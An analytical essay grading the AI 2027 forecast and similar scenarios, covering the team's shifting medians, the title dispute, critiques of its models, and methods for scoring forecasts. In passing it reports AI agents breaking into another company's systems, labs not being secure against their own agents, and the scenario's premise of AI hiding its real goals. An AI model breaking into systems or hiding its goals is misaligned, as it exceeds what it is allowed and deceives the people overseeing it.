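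Alexander was more direct in Astral Codex Ten. He summarised the story as what "we think" will happen, with AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. He then asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". Since the previous summer, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, had shifted from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which the team did not feel safe ruling out.

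Most of these labels are compatible. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year, have a later median, and consider the story her best guess about what would happen if 2027 turned out to be right. She can also call the story one of many possible futures, as the writers did, because that description is consistent with almost any forecast.

The 80th percentile is harder to reconcile with Kokotajlo's most likely year of 2027 and his median in 2028. It means there is about a 20% chance that events move at least as fast as in the story. Suppose he gave the intelligence explosion a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Since his median was in 2028, he must have put the chance at 50% or more by the end of that year, which leaves at least 30% for 2028 alone. His most likely year would then have been 2028. For it to be 2027 with the same median, he needed to put the chance of arrival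 by the end of 2027 at 25% or more.

The labels therefore can't all describe Kokotajlo's view of a single milestone. The 80th percentile makes more sense as a rough summary of the whole team's views, because Alexander offered it just after mentioning the colleagues who expected slower progress. The difference between 20% and 25% is small, but Kokotajlo's own figure could have been much higher than 25%, so a critic who wants to score him for 2027 shouldn't use Alexander's number.

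### Why the year stayed the same

The team began its first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He said he based that date on arguments about training AI systems to act independently and on a very crude early version of one of the models the team later published. The later modelling and other new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the story back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and hardly change its implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the models that 2027 was no longer plausible.

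Lifland has similarly explained that the draft was nearly final when Kokotajlo changed his mind, and that AI 2027 was supposed to express Kokotajlo's view rather than an average of the writers' views. Lifland thought giving one person the final say was better than deciding by committee. He said the others considered 2027 plausible enough, and close enough to a modal scenario, to be happy to help. He has since said it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

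He said the team had not explicitly considered how well the date would spread, but he also recalled giving some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon. He wasn't sure whether this had affected his decision, so accuracy may not have been the only reason for keeping 2027.

On 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword calling 2027 "our" modal year. "Our" was a simplification, since 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode and a member of the team had earlier said that most of the writers' modes were around 2027 or 2028.

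In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a longer clarification objecting to press reports that implied the team had ever been confident of 2027. Some newspapers had also attributed the dates on the team's new forecasting website to Kokotajlo, when the default settings were Lifland's. The team had explained this on the page, but it still changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. It also conceded that people could easily make the mistake of comparing the old mode with the new medians, because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

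The November note is consistent with the statements of April 2025, so it wasn't an excuse invented after slower progress. But the note is in the foreword, while most readers in April would have had to find the same information in a footnote or a separate blog post.

### How the medians moved

The January clarification includes a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Later updates focus on an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The automated coder is somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder in the story. The table keeps AGI and the automated coder separate.

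| When stated | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
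| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both of Kokotajlo's medians moved by about a year and a half in three months, but comparing dates across the columns would suggest a move of two and a half years, from December 2030 to mid-2028. Even the team's history of AGI forecasts combines statements about different milestones. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 comes from a remark about a "point of no return", and his entry for November 2023 from an estimate of when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs. The April 2025 entry uses Alexander's sentence about the intelligence explosion. These milestones are probably similar enough for the dates to show the general direction of Kokotajlo's views, but not for precise comparisons.

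Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the earlier dates in April. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and recent models had continued the fast trend in task length. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first changes came from measurements, but this last one was a judgement about how far AI still had to go, and another forecaster could have seen the same model and left the requirement at three years.

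In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also tried a method that doesn't depend on task length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimated how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and projected that speed-up forward. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers now work at 2 times normal speed, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that programmers will work at 20 times normal speed when the automated coder arrives. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The team also calculated a doubling time of about 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whom it suspected of overestimating the benefit. That doubling time would put the automated coder near the end of 2027.

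The medians also don't show how wide the forecasts were. In August, Kokotajlo gave the automated coder an 80% chance of arriving between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. An arrival in 2031 would count heavily against Kokotajlo's August forecast but would be only one year after Lifland's median.

### The November 2026 update

The team's forecast moved much further three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They define its arrival as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In AI 2027, such a system arrives in August 2027. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had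 given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, the August version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

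If METR is right, that is strong evidence against the August model. If a rival forecast had given the same result a 40% chance, its odds relative to the August model would rise more than tenfold. But METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, and the model's error would be much smaller at the low end of that range.

The team then tried several ways of predicting when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Other simple projections gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. The runs of the team's full model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods rely on data about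 one company, Anthropic, some of it from Anthropic's own staff. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The team's median forecast for the superhuman researcher is now 2027, rather than that year being a fast case. If 2027 ends without one and nobody has slowed progress, that will be an outcome Lifland and colleagues considered less likely than not. They disagree more about whether AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, with estimates from 35% to 65%.

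### The dispute over the title

Critics of the title accept that the writers disclosed their uncertainty but think the title doesn't fit what they disclosed. In an online discussion, one critic found the choice of the mode a bit disingenuous and wondered why the team hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031, which would have kept it relevant for longer. The critic feared that if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would say that technologists are always wrong and ignore the warning, even though it might still be correct.

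Max Harms agreed with 2027 as a mode, but he predicted in his essay that readers would call the story too fast. His prediction supports the critics' concern about how people would receive the story.

Some of the damage to the warning may have come before 2027 began. In January 2026, the Romanian outlet Antena 3 ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The article relayed the Guardian's report on the team's new model and mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that some members of the team had expected later dates, but the headline presented the revision as a reprieve. Ten months later the team thought the danger was closer than ever. We can't tell from the headline how many people stopped worrying, but it shows that readers may get a misleading impression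 even when the article describes the mode correctly.

Lifland replied that a mode is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is open about it. By this standard, 2027 was acceptable for Kokotajlo, who must have given it a substantial probability. Whether the team was open enough is more debatable. Readers of the footnote or Alexander's post could learn that the medians were later, but many people saw the title and read neither.

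Another defence compares the scenario to a project plan. Someone may expect a job to take six months but list steps that add up to only four, because the other two months allow for delays that can't be predicted individually. The four-month list is easier for colleagues to follow and criticise. The critic answered that if delays are normal, the later date is the one on which things go roughly as expected. Both points are right, because a plan with no allowance for delays explains each step well but gives a poor estimate of when the work will finish.

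The title "AI 2027: a fast scenario" would have been less misleading and would not have required rewriting the story. Readers would have known that the story described the fast end of the writers' forecasts, and a sentence below the title could have given each writer's median and probability for 2027. These changes would have answered most of the criticism, but not the objection that 2027 was too early even for a fast scenario.

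### titotal's critique of the models

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism of the forecast's basis. He criticized the models used to predict when the superhuman coder would arrive. One model projected METR's task lengths forward, and the team gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

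If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from. titotal pointed out that even if AI systems started with tasks that take a nanosecond, the curve would still produce a superhuman coder at about the same time. Someone who reran the full simulation with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still got a median of 2035. Because the model's forecast depends so little on how good AI is today, measurements of current ability give it little support.

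titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other predicted tasks of a few months. The data available in 2025 could not tell them apart. Forecasters had to choose a curve for other reasons, and titotal thought the reasons the team gave were weak.

The team preferred a second model, which added the time needed to close the gaps between test performance and real work. It was supposed to start from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. titotal found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of that date instead of the curve the team had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those estimates, although they differed considerably from its results.

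Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median, then changed this to say it plausibly would. That July, Lifland gave a later median date for AGI, partly because of corrections to the model.

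Kokotajlo had held 2027 as his median since December 2022, before the published models existed, so the claim that 2027 rested on weak models is only partly right. The modelling helped push him towards a later date, and if the models deserve no weight, neither does that reason for moving later. Lifland had already discounted the models. According to AI Futures Project, the two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030, partly because the models might be flawed or missing something important.

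The models may nevertheless have made 2027 look better supported than it was. The team published them as research behind the scenario, with graphs and simulations, so a reader would reasonably have given the date more credit than if Kokotajlo had only given his judgement. titotal's curves are good evidence that anyone's probabilities in 2025 should have been spread over many years. That weakens a claim of 25% or more for 2027, but it weakens the claim that 2027 was plausible much less and does not rule it out.

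### Acting on a chance below 50%

titotal advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and objected to anyone basing life decisions on the models. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland answered that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. His example was going to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone might see a 10% chance that AGI arrives during the degree, in which case they would regret enrolling, and still go because the other 90% makes it worthwhile.

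The example supports using probabilities well below 50%, but it also shows why the number matters. The student would enrol at 10% but might not at 60%, and she couldn't decide from a story labelled only "plausible". Similarly, a government might fund emergency plans and better security at AI laboratories on a 10% chance of superintelligence within three years, but need a much higher probability before redirecting a large part of the economy.

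The team can therefore justify warning about an outcome it considers less likely than not, as long as readers know roughly how likely it is. It should call for only as strong a response as that probability and the possible harm warrant.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that from August 2026 the team's forecasts will also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The team admitted that it had not been clear about whether its earlier dates allowed for attempts to slow AI down. Its supplementary materials had implied that they did, but the writers hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite.

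This makes the older medians harder to compare with the newer ones. If Kokotajlo's earlier dates included some allowance for regulation and his August dates did not, part of the move towards 2027 came from changing the question. The team did not report how large that part was.

An event can also be likely under a condition but unlikely overall. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if companies or governments do. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. She can truthfully say that the researcher will probably arrive by then if there is no slowdown, and also that, overall, it probably won't.

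If a slowdown happens, her 60% forecast may never resolve. A bet on it would usually be called off and the stakes returned, because nobody would learn what unrestricted progress would have produced. A slowdown is plausible. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, it announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models.

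The team has worded the condition in two ways. One requires progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which arguably ended with the first two-week pause, so a critic could never test the forecast if those words were taken literally. The November forecast excludes only a "substantial deliberate slowdown", which a short pause at one company might not be. But if a superhuman researcher arrived on 10 January 2028, the team could still say that the August pause alone had pushed it past the deadline. A fixed allowance would settle such cases. For example, the team could extend the deadline by one month for each month that the leading company suspends training, and treat the forecast as void only after the suspensions total six months.

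Excluding every case with a slowdown would also bias the grading if people slow down mainly when progress becomes alarming. Suppose the researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 in 60 of 100 possible futures if nobody intervened. Governments see the danger and intervene in half of those 60, but have no reason to act in the other 40. The researcher then arrives in 30 of the 70 futures without a slowdown, or 43%. A forecaster who had correctly given a 60% chance of arrival without intervention would look overconfident, because the exclusion removed half of the futures in which the researcher would have arrived.

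### Warnings meant to prevent what they describe

In April 2025, the team wrote that AI 2027 was not a recommendation, but they hoped to start a conversation about steering towards better futures. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If people follow that advice, the superhuman researcher will probably not arrive in 2027, and the prediction will be false partly because of the warning.

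A warning of this kind can still be right if people act on it and prevent the outcome. If a council closes a bridge because someone warned that lorries would make it collapse, engineers can still inspect the bridge to check the warning. Nobody can inspect AI systems that a company decided not to train, so the best substitute is to check predictions about the period before the slowdown, such as how much AI was already speeding up research.

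The forecaster should also have to show that someone changed course, and that the change was large enough to matter. General fear of AI or a speech isn't enough. Antena 3 reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, seemed to allude to AI 2027 in an interview in May 2025, but an allusion doesn't show that any training was delayed. OpenAI's pauses did interrupt training, but they followed incidents with its own agents. They could therefore excuse a late date under the no-slowdown condition, but they aren't evidence that the scenario influenced anyone.

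A forecast can also help to bring about what it describes. One reader of titotal's critique worried that AI 2027 would encourage people who want the United States to race China, and so increase the risk of conflict between the two countries. If governments sped up AI development because a scenario convinced them that superintelligence was close, its early arrival would be weaker evidence that the writers had understood the technology, since the scenario would have helped to cause it.

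## Scenarios that have been graded against events

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a dated scenario that preceded AI 2027, in August 2021. It describes AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026 and appeared more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Readers have since graded both essays against events, and the AI 2027 team has graded the early part of its own story. All three works give few probabilities, so the graders had to decide which statements counted as predictions and how closely events had to match them.

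### Kokotajlo's first scenario

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says he made his best guess at a plausible continuation of each year but was not confident that every detail would happen. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader selected and graded 35 claims about the scenario's first three years.

| Year | Claims graded | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
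|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row gives 9 partly correct claims and 7 wrong ones, the sums of the yearly figures, while the published totals are 8 and 6. The yearly figures also give an average score of 1.34 rather than the published 1.43, on a scale where a correct claim earns 2 points and a partly correct one earns 1. With either set of totals, slightly more than half of the claims were fully correct. That share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before.

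How impressive 19 out of 35 is depends on how hard the claims were. The grader rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on) and multiplied the rating by the points for correctness. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of 10. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in an earlier study that used the same method, but the grader called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking ahead 36 years on average.

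This method favours bold claims. A claim of difficulty 5 scores 10 points if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong, so one with a 25% chance of being correct has an expected score of 2.5. A claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to be correct scores only 2. The score is therefore useful for finding people with surprising ideas, but it can't show whether they knew how likely those ideas were to be wrong.

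The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and had to judge in 2025 how surprising a claim had been in 2021. The grader changed several scores after Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, saw the first version, but Lifland didn't check every score. The grader also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the claims for 2022 and 2023. Its scores for correctness differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, so two careful people would probably disagree less.

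But people disagree about these claims. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would build substantially bigger models in 2024. The grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. Collier suggested to him that he had got it wrong, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. Both verdicts are defensible because the essay doesn't say how much bigger a model has to be to count as "substantially" bigger.

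In the same interview, Kokotajlo counted the development of chatbots into AI agents among his successes. He had expected companies to train models to produce text, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to work in groups that check each other's answers. He had also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant. His main failure was the essay's prediction that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate political camps, which he thinks was basically wrong. He also wrongly expected companies to produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems instead. He probably overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but said his predictions had been "insufficiently quantitative" to show by how much.

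He sometimes predicted too little change. For example, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

The propaganda prediction is hard to resolve even after its date has passed, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo thinks the real effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing. A grader who marks the claim wrong is relying on the absence of visible signs of an effect.

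Kokotajlo said reality had come closer to the story than he expected. If he had recorded in 2021 that he expected a third of his claims to come true, 19 of the 35 coming true would suggest he had been underconfident, which is also a calibration error. Without such a record, the result shows only that he had a good sense of where the technology was going.

That counts in favour of AI 2027, which he wrote by a similar method, but it is hard to say how much. He told Collier that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI systems that automate AI research, so it may be harder to get right. He also thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years in the earlier essay. Readers also have more reason to grade a 2021 essay that looks prescient than a forgotten one, so the graded essays probably make forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are.

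### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. The wording suggests that he considered the chance too large to ignore, but not whether he meant 20% or 70%. If 2027 ends without such a model, critics who call the essay wrong will be treating his claim as a prediction that it would happen, which is not quite what he wrote. Defenders could still call the essay right on the grounds that the event really was plausible, but almost no outcome could show the claim to be wrong by that standard.

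Aschenbrenner's claims about what drives progress are easier to test because they contain numbers. He expected the computing power used for the largest models to roughly triple each year (half an order of magnitude) and better algorithms to contribute as much again, so that "effective compute" would grow tenfold annually. Nathan Delisle checked these figures one year after publication and found the overall pace roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that gap equals about six months of progress, so a single model can't show whether progress is a few months ahead of or behind his forecast.

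Two later evaluations disagreed about Aschenbrenner's worst prediction. One, from March 2026, was done mostly by Anthropic's model Claude and rated AI revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, didn't seem so bad, and the evaluator agreed that the rating had been harsh. In August, Reuters put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. If a grader may add the two together, revenue passed $100 billion a few weeks later than predicted.

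A scorecard published at the two-year mark instead gave its only "wrong" verdict to the prediction that open-source models would fade while American companies kept their best methods secret. Its author estimated that open models from China were only three to six months behind the leading ones. Of the other seven claims, the author rated three on track (including investment growth, which had exceeded the forecast), left two open and thought two were too early to grade. The scorecard didn't cover revenue. If it had, and the author had agreed with the March evaluation, there would have been two wrong verdicts.

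The verdict on open-source models also depends on how the essay is read. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which is still true. The scorecard's author graded the broader claim because the essay's advice about protecting secrets depends on it. He or she also promised to reopen the verdict if open models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row. This is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous claim, because readers can see which interpretation was graded.

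### Measuring AI 2027 by its pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 mostly by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's, and marked few of them simply right or wrong. If AI 2027 reaches some figure six months after publication and the real world takes eight months, real progress is at 6/8, or 75%, of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
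|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Task length at 80% success, on METR's tests | Central path of the team's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace |
| The same measure | Curve the team published by mistake | 0.66 times the pace |
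| Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software | Rises during 2025 | By December, only about where the story had started |

The programming score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, while revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Computing power mostly kept pace with the forecast, although the team's best guess was that nobody had completed a training run substantially larger than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

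The overall result was about 65%, but other ways of combining the items gave figures from 58% to 84%, largely because seven of the 15 items concern computing power. If those seven had an average pace of 100% and the other eight averaged 53%, the average of all 15 would be 75%. If the items were instead grouped into five equally weighted categories, with computing power as one and the other four at 53% each, the average would be about 62%. These paces are invented, but the resulting averages are close to the team's two averages. The team's median for individual items was higher, at 84%, because a few very slow items lower a mean much more than a median.

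Uplift was probably the slowest, with a pace that Kokotajlo later gave as 17%. The measured pace can be low even if uplift grows as much as predicted, because the scenario may have started from too high an estimate. Suppose AI 2027 starts with AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 and has that grow to 1.5 by the end of the year, while the true figure grows from 1.1 to 1.3. After nine months the world has only reached the scenario's starting point, so the measured pace is close to zero. Something like this happened, because AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. It did so partly because of a METR experiment, published after the scenario, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In replies to readers, the team said the grade for uplift was arguably too harsh. But it had overestimated how much AI was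 helping when it wrote the scenario, and a reader who relied on the scenario would have made the same mistake.

The team raised its overall estimate to about 75% of the story's pace in July 2026. In August, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of combining them. For this later grading, the team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. Progress had also sped up on some measures. Lifland, for example, said company valuations had gone from 44% of the story's pace to about on trend within a few months. The overall figures don't show how much of the increase came from faster progress and how much from removing the older predictions.

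The August grading also found errors that can't be measured as progress being faster or slower than predicted. In the mid-2026 section of AI 2027, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a priority. The team thought it would have heard if this had happened, and marked it as a miss. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic probably hadn't reached the level of security described in AI 2027, because they weren't yet secure against their own AI agents. The largest numerical error was about how important the public considers AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase, but the team felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. The team may be right, but readers have reason to be suspicious when a forecaster doubts a measure only after it contradicts the forecast.

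### Whether a slower pace can refute the story

The team calculates a milestone's new date by dividing the time it takes in the story by the pace, so any pace above zero gives a date. In AI 2027, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, that happens in mid-2027, at 60% in early 2028, and at 10% in late 2042. A forecaster who used only this calculation could keep postponing superintelligence for decades without ever having to say that the story was wrong.

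Critics have used the same calculation. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) suggests that if early predictions about AI agents took twice as long as expected to come true, self-improving AI might arrive in 2029 instead of 2027. The post calls this highly speculative and adds that later milestones might be delayed even more, since the early ones were the easiest to predict. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo also adjusted for later delays. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

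A slow pace is evidence against the claim that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027, and so against anyone who gave that claim a high probability. It is only weak evidence against the claim that AI will automate AI research and then improve very quickly, because that could happen later. The team's method also gives graders a way to reject the story. Before calculating a pace, they should check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". But the team did not say in advance what would count as veering off.

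A single figure for the pace of progress is also a poor summary when some predictions are much further off than others. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quoted Scott Alexander's review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She was close on how much companies would spend on computing and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she estimated that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and the second by 243. A grader who averaged her inputs would have given her a good mark, even though the error about algorithms was large enough to throw off her final date.

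Comparing AI 2027's milestones with each other tests its reasoning better than comparing them with the calendar. Its central claim is that AI systems that are good at programming speed up AI research, which then produces better systems sooner. In the path the team now uses for comparison, by the end of 2026 AI can complete programming tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time, and it speeds up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9. Suppose real systems reach that level on three-week tasks, whether in 2026 or 2029, but careful studies find that they speed up research by less than 20%. A delay couldn't explain that result, because the comparison begins only when AI has reached the required ability. If the result had a 5% chance under the AI 2027 model and a 50% chance under a rival model in which experiments and computing power limit research, it would favor the rival model by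 10 to 1.

The second step in the argument could also be wrong. AI might double the speed of research on software while new models improve no faster than before, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Two or three years of that would be strong evidence against a rapid jump to superintelligence, even if every earlier milestone had arrived on time.

In February 2026, the results looked a little like the first kind of failure. Task length was on pace with one version of the forecast, but uplift was far behind. Later evidence is mixed. The METR estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would put the effect of AI on progress at Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work at OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly overstate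 what AI can do. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in real work grew much more slowly than AI 2027 predicts, and he thinks the gap is widening.

METR's estimate is more relevant to the central claim because it concerns the speed of research, but it has a wide range and applies to one company. Naam's evidence is about ordinary use, where a task may fail for reasons that matter less to a company automating its own research. If uplift at other companies stays low while benchmark task lengths keep growing, the AI 2027 model will be hard to defend, whatever the date is.

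### What a hit rate leaves out

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record and simpler verdicts, but its predictions also lack probabilities. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

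If partial successes count as misses, about 48% of these 69 predictions came true. A forecaster who had privately given each prediction a 48% chance would have been well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Another who had given each a 90% chance would have had the same hit rate but been badly overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.43. Since nobody recorded any probabilities, readers can't know which forecaster the writers resemble.

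A count of hits doesn't show how much skill the predictions took, because that depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. State of AI Report reasonably argues that most of its predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, and that someone could get a high hit rate by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. If an informed outsider would have given such events a 20% chance, about 14 of the 69 should have come true, and 33 would be excellent. If the outsider would have said 50%, 33 is about what one would expect without special insight. Hit rates also vary by subject. Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, predictions about the industry scored 75%, while those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%.

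How partial verdicts are counted makes a large difference in some years. The predictions made in 2025 scored two hits, five partials and three misses, which is 20% under strict counting and 45% with half credit for partials. Even a hit can depend on a generous reading. State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and counted this as a hit because the Chinese model Kimi K3 led a single web development ranking in July 2026. The report admits that this wasn't overall leadership.

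The review is stricter than the AI 2027 team about timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss, although spending later passed that amount, on the principle that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The AI 2027 method would have given the same prediction a pace below 100% and a new date. A reader deciding what to do this year needs to know about the miss, but the pace is more useful for judging whether the trend is real.

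### Who grades, and against whom

Many of these graders were assessing their own work or a colleague's. The AI 2027 team published its data and preferred a method that gave it a lower grade than averaging the individual items would have. But the team also chose the items, decided what counted as an OpenBrain equivalent and wrote the comments on the story. One reader asked how the team could call the descriptions of Agent-1, the story's first powerful research model, mostly correct when no real system seemed able to do tasks as long as Agent-1's. The team had graded each of the several abilities in the description separately. Another reader pointed out that the public now gets new models only about a month after the companies do, whereas the story seemed to imply a longer gap. The team agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this.

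Some of the statements that came true were already true when the scenario was published. AI 2027 describes how companies train models to follow a written list of principles. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that companies were already doing this at publication, and wrote that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Such statements make a story easier to follow, but a grader should leave them out of the total. If seven of ten statements turn out correct, but four of those seven were already true at publication, the forecaster got three of six predictions right.

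Other claims may stay ungraded until it is too late. One commenter noted that people can measure programming scores and revenue but have no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned. The story's race ending depends on AI systems that hide their real goals, so a model that behaves well could be either aligned or hiding its goals.

The AI 2027 grades are hard to interpret because there is no rival scenario with its own numbers to compare them with. Suppose a sceptic had published the same story at half the speed. If real progress ran at 65% of the AI 2027 pace, AI 2027 would be too fast by a factor of 1.54 and the sceptic too slow by a factor of 1.3, so the sceptic would be closer. At 75%, the factors would be 1.33 and 1.5, so AI 2027 would be closer. The team's revision between February and July would therefore have changed which forecast was closer.

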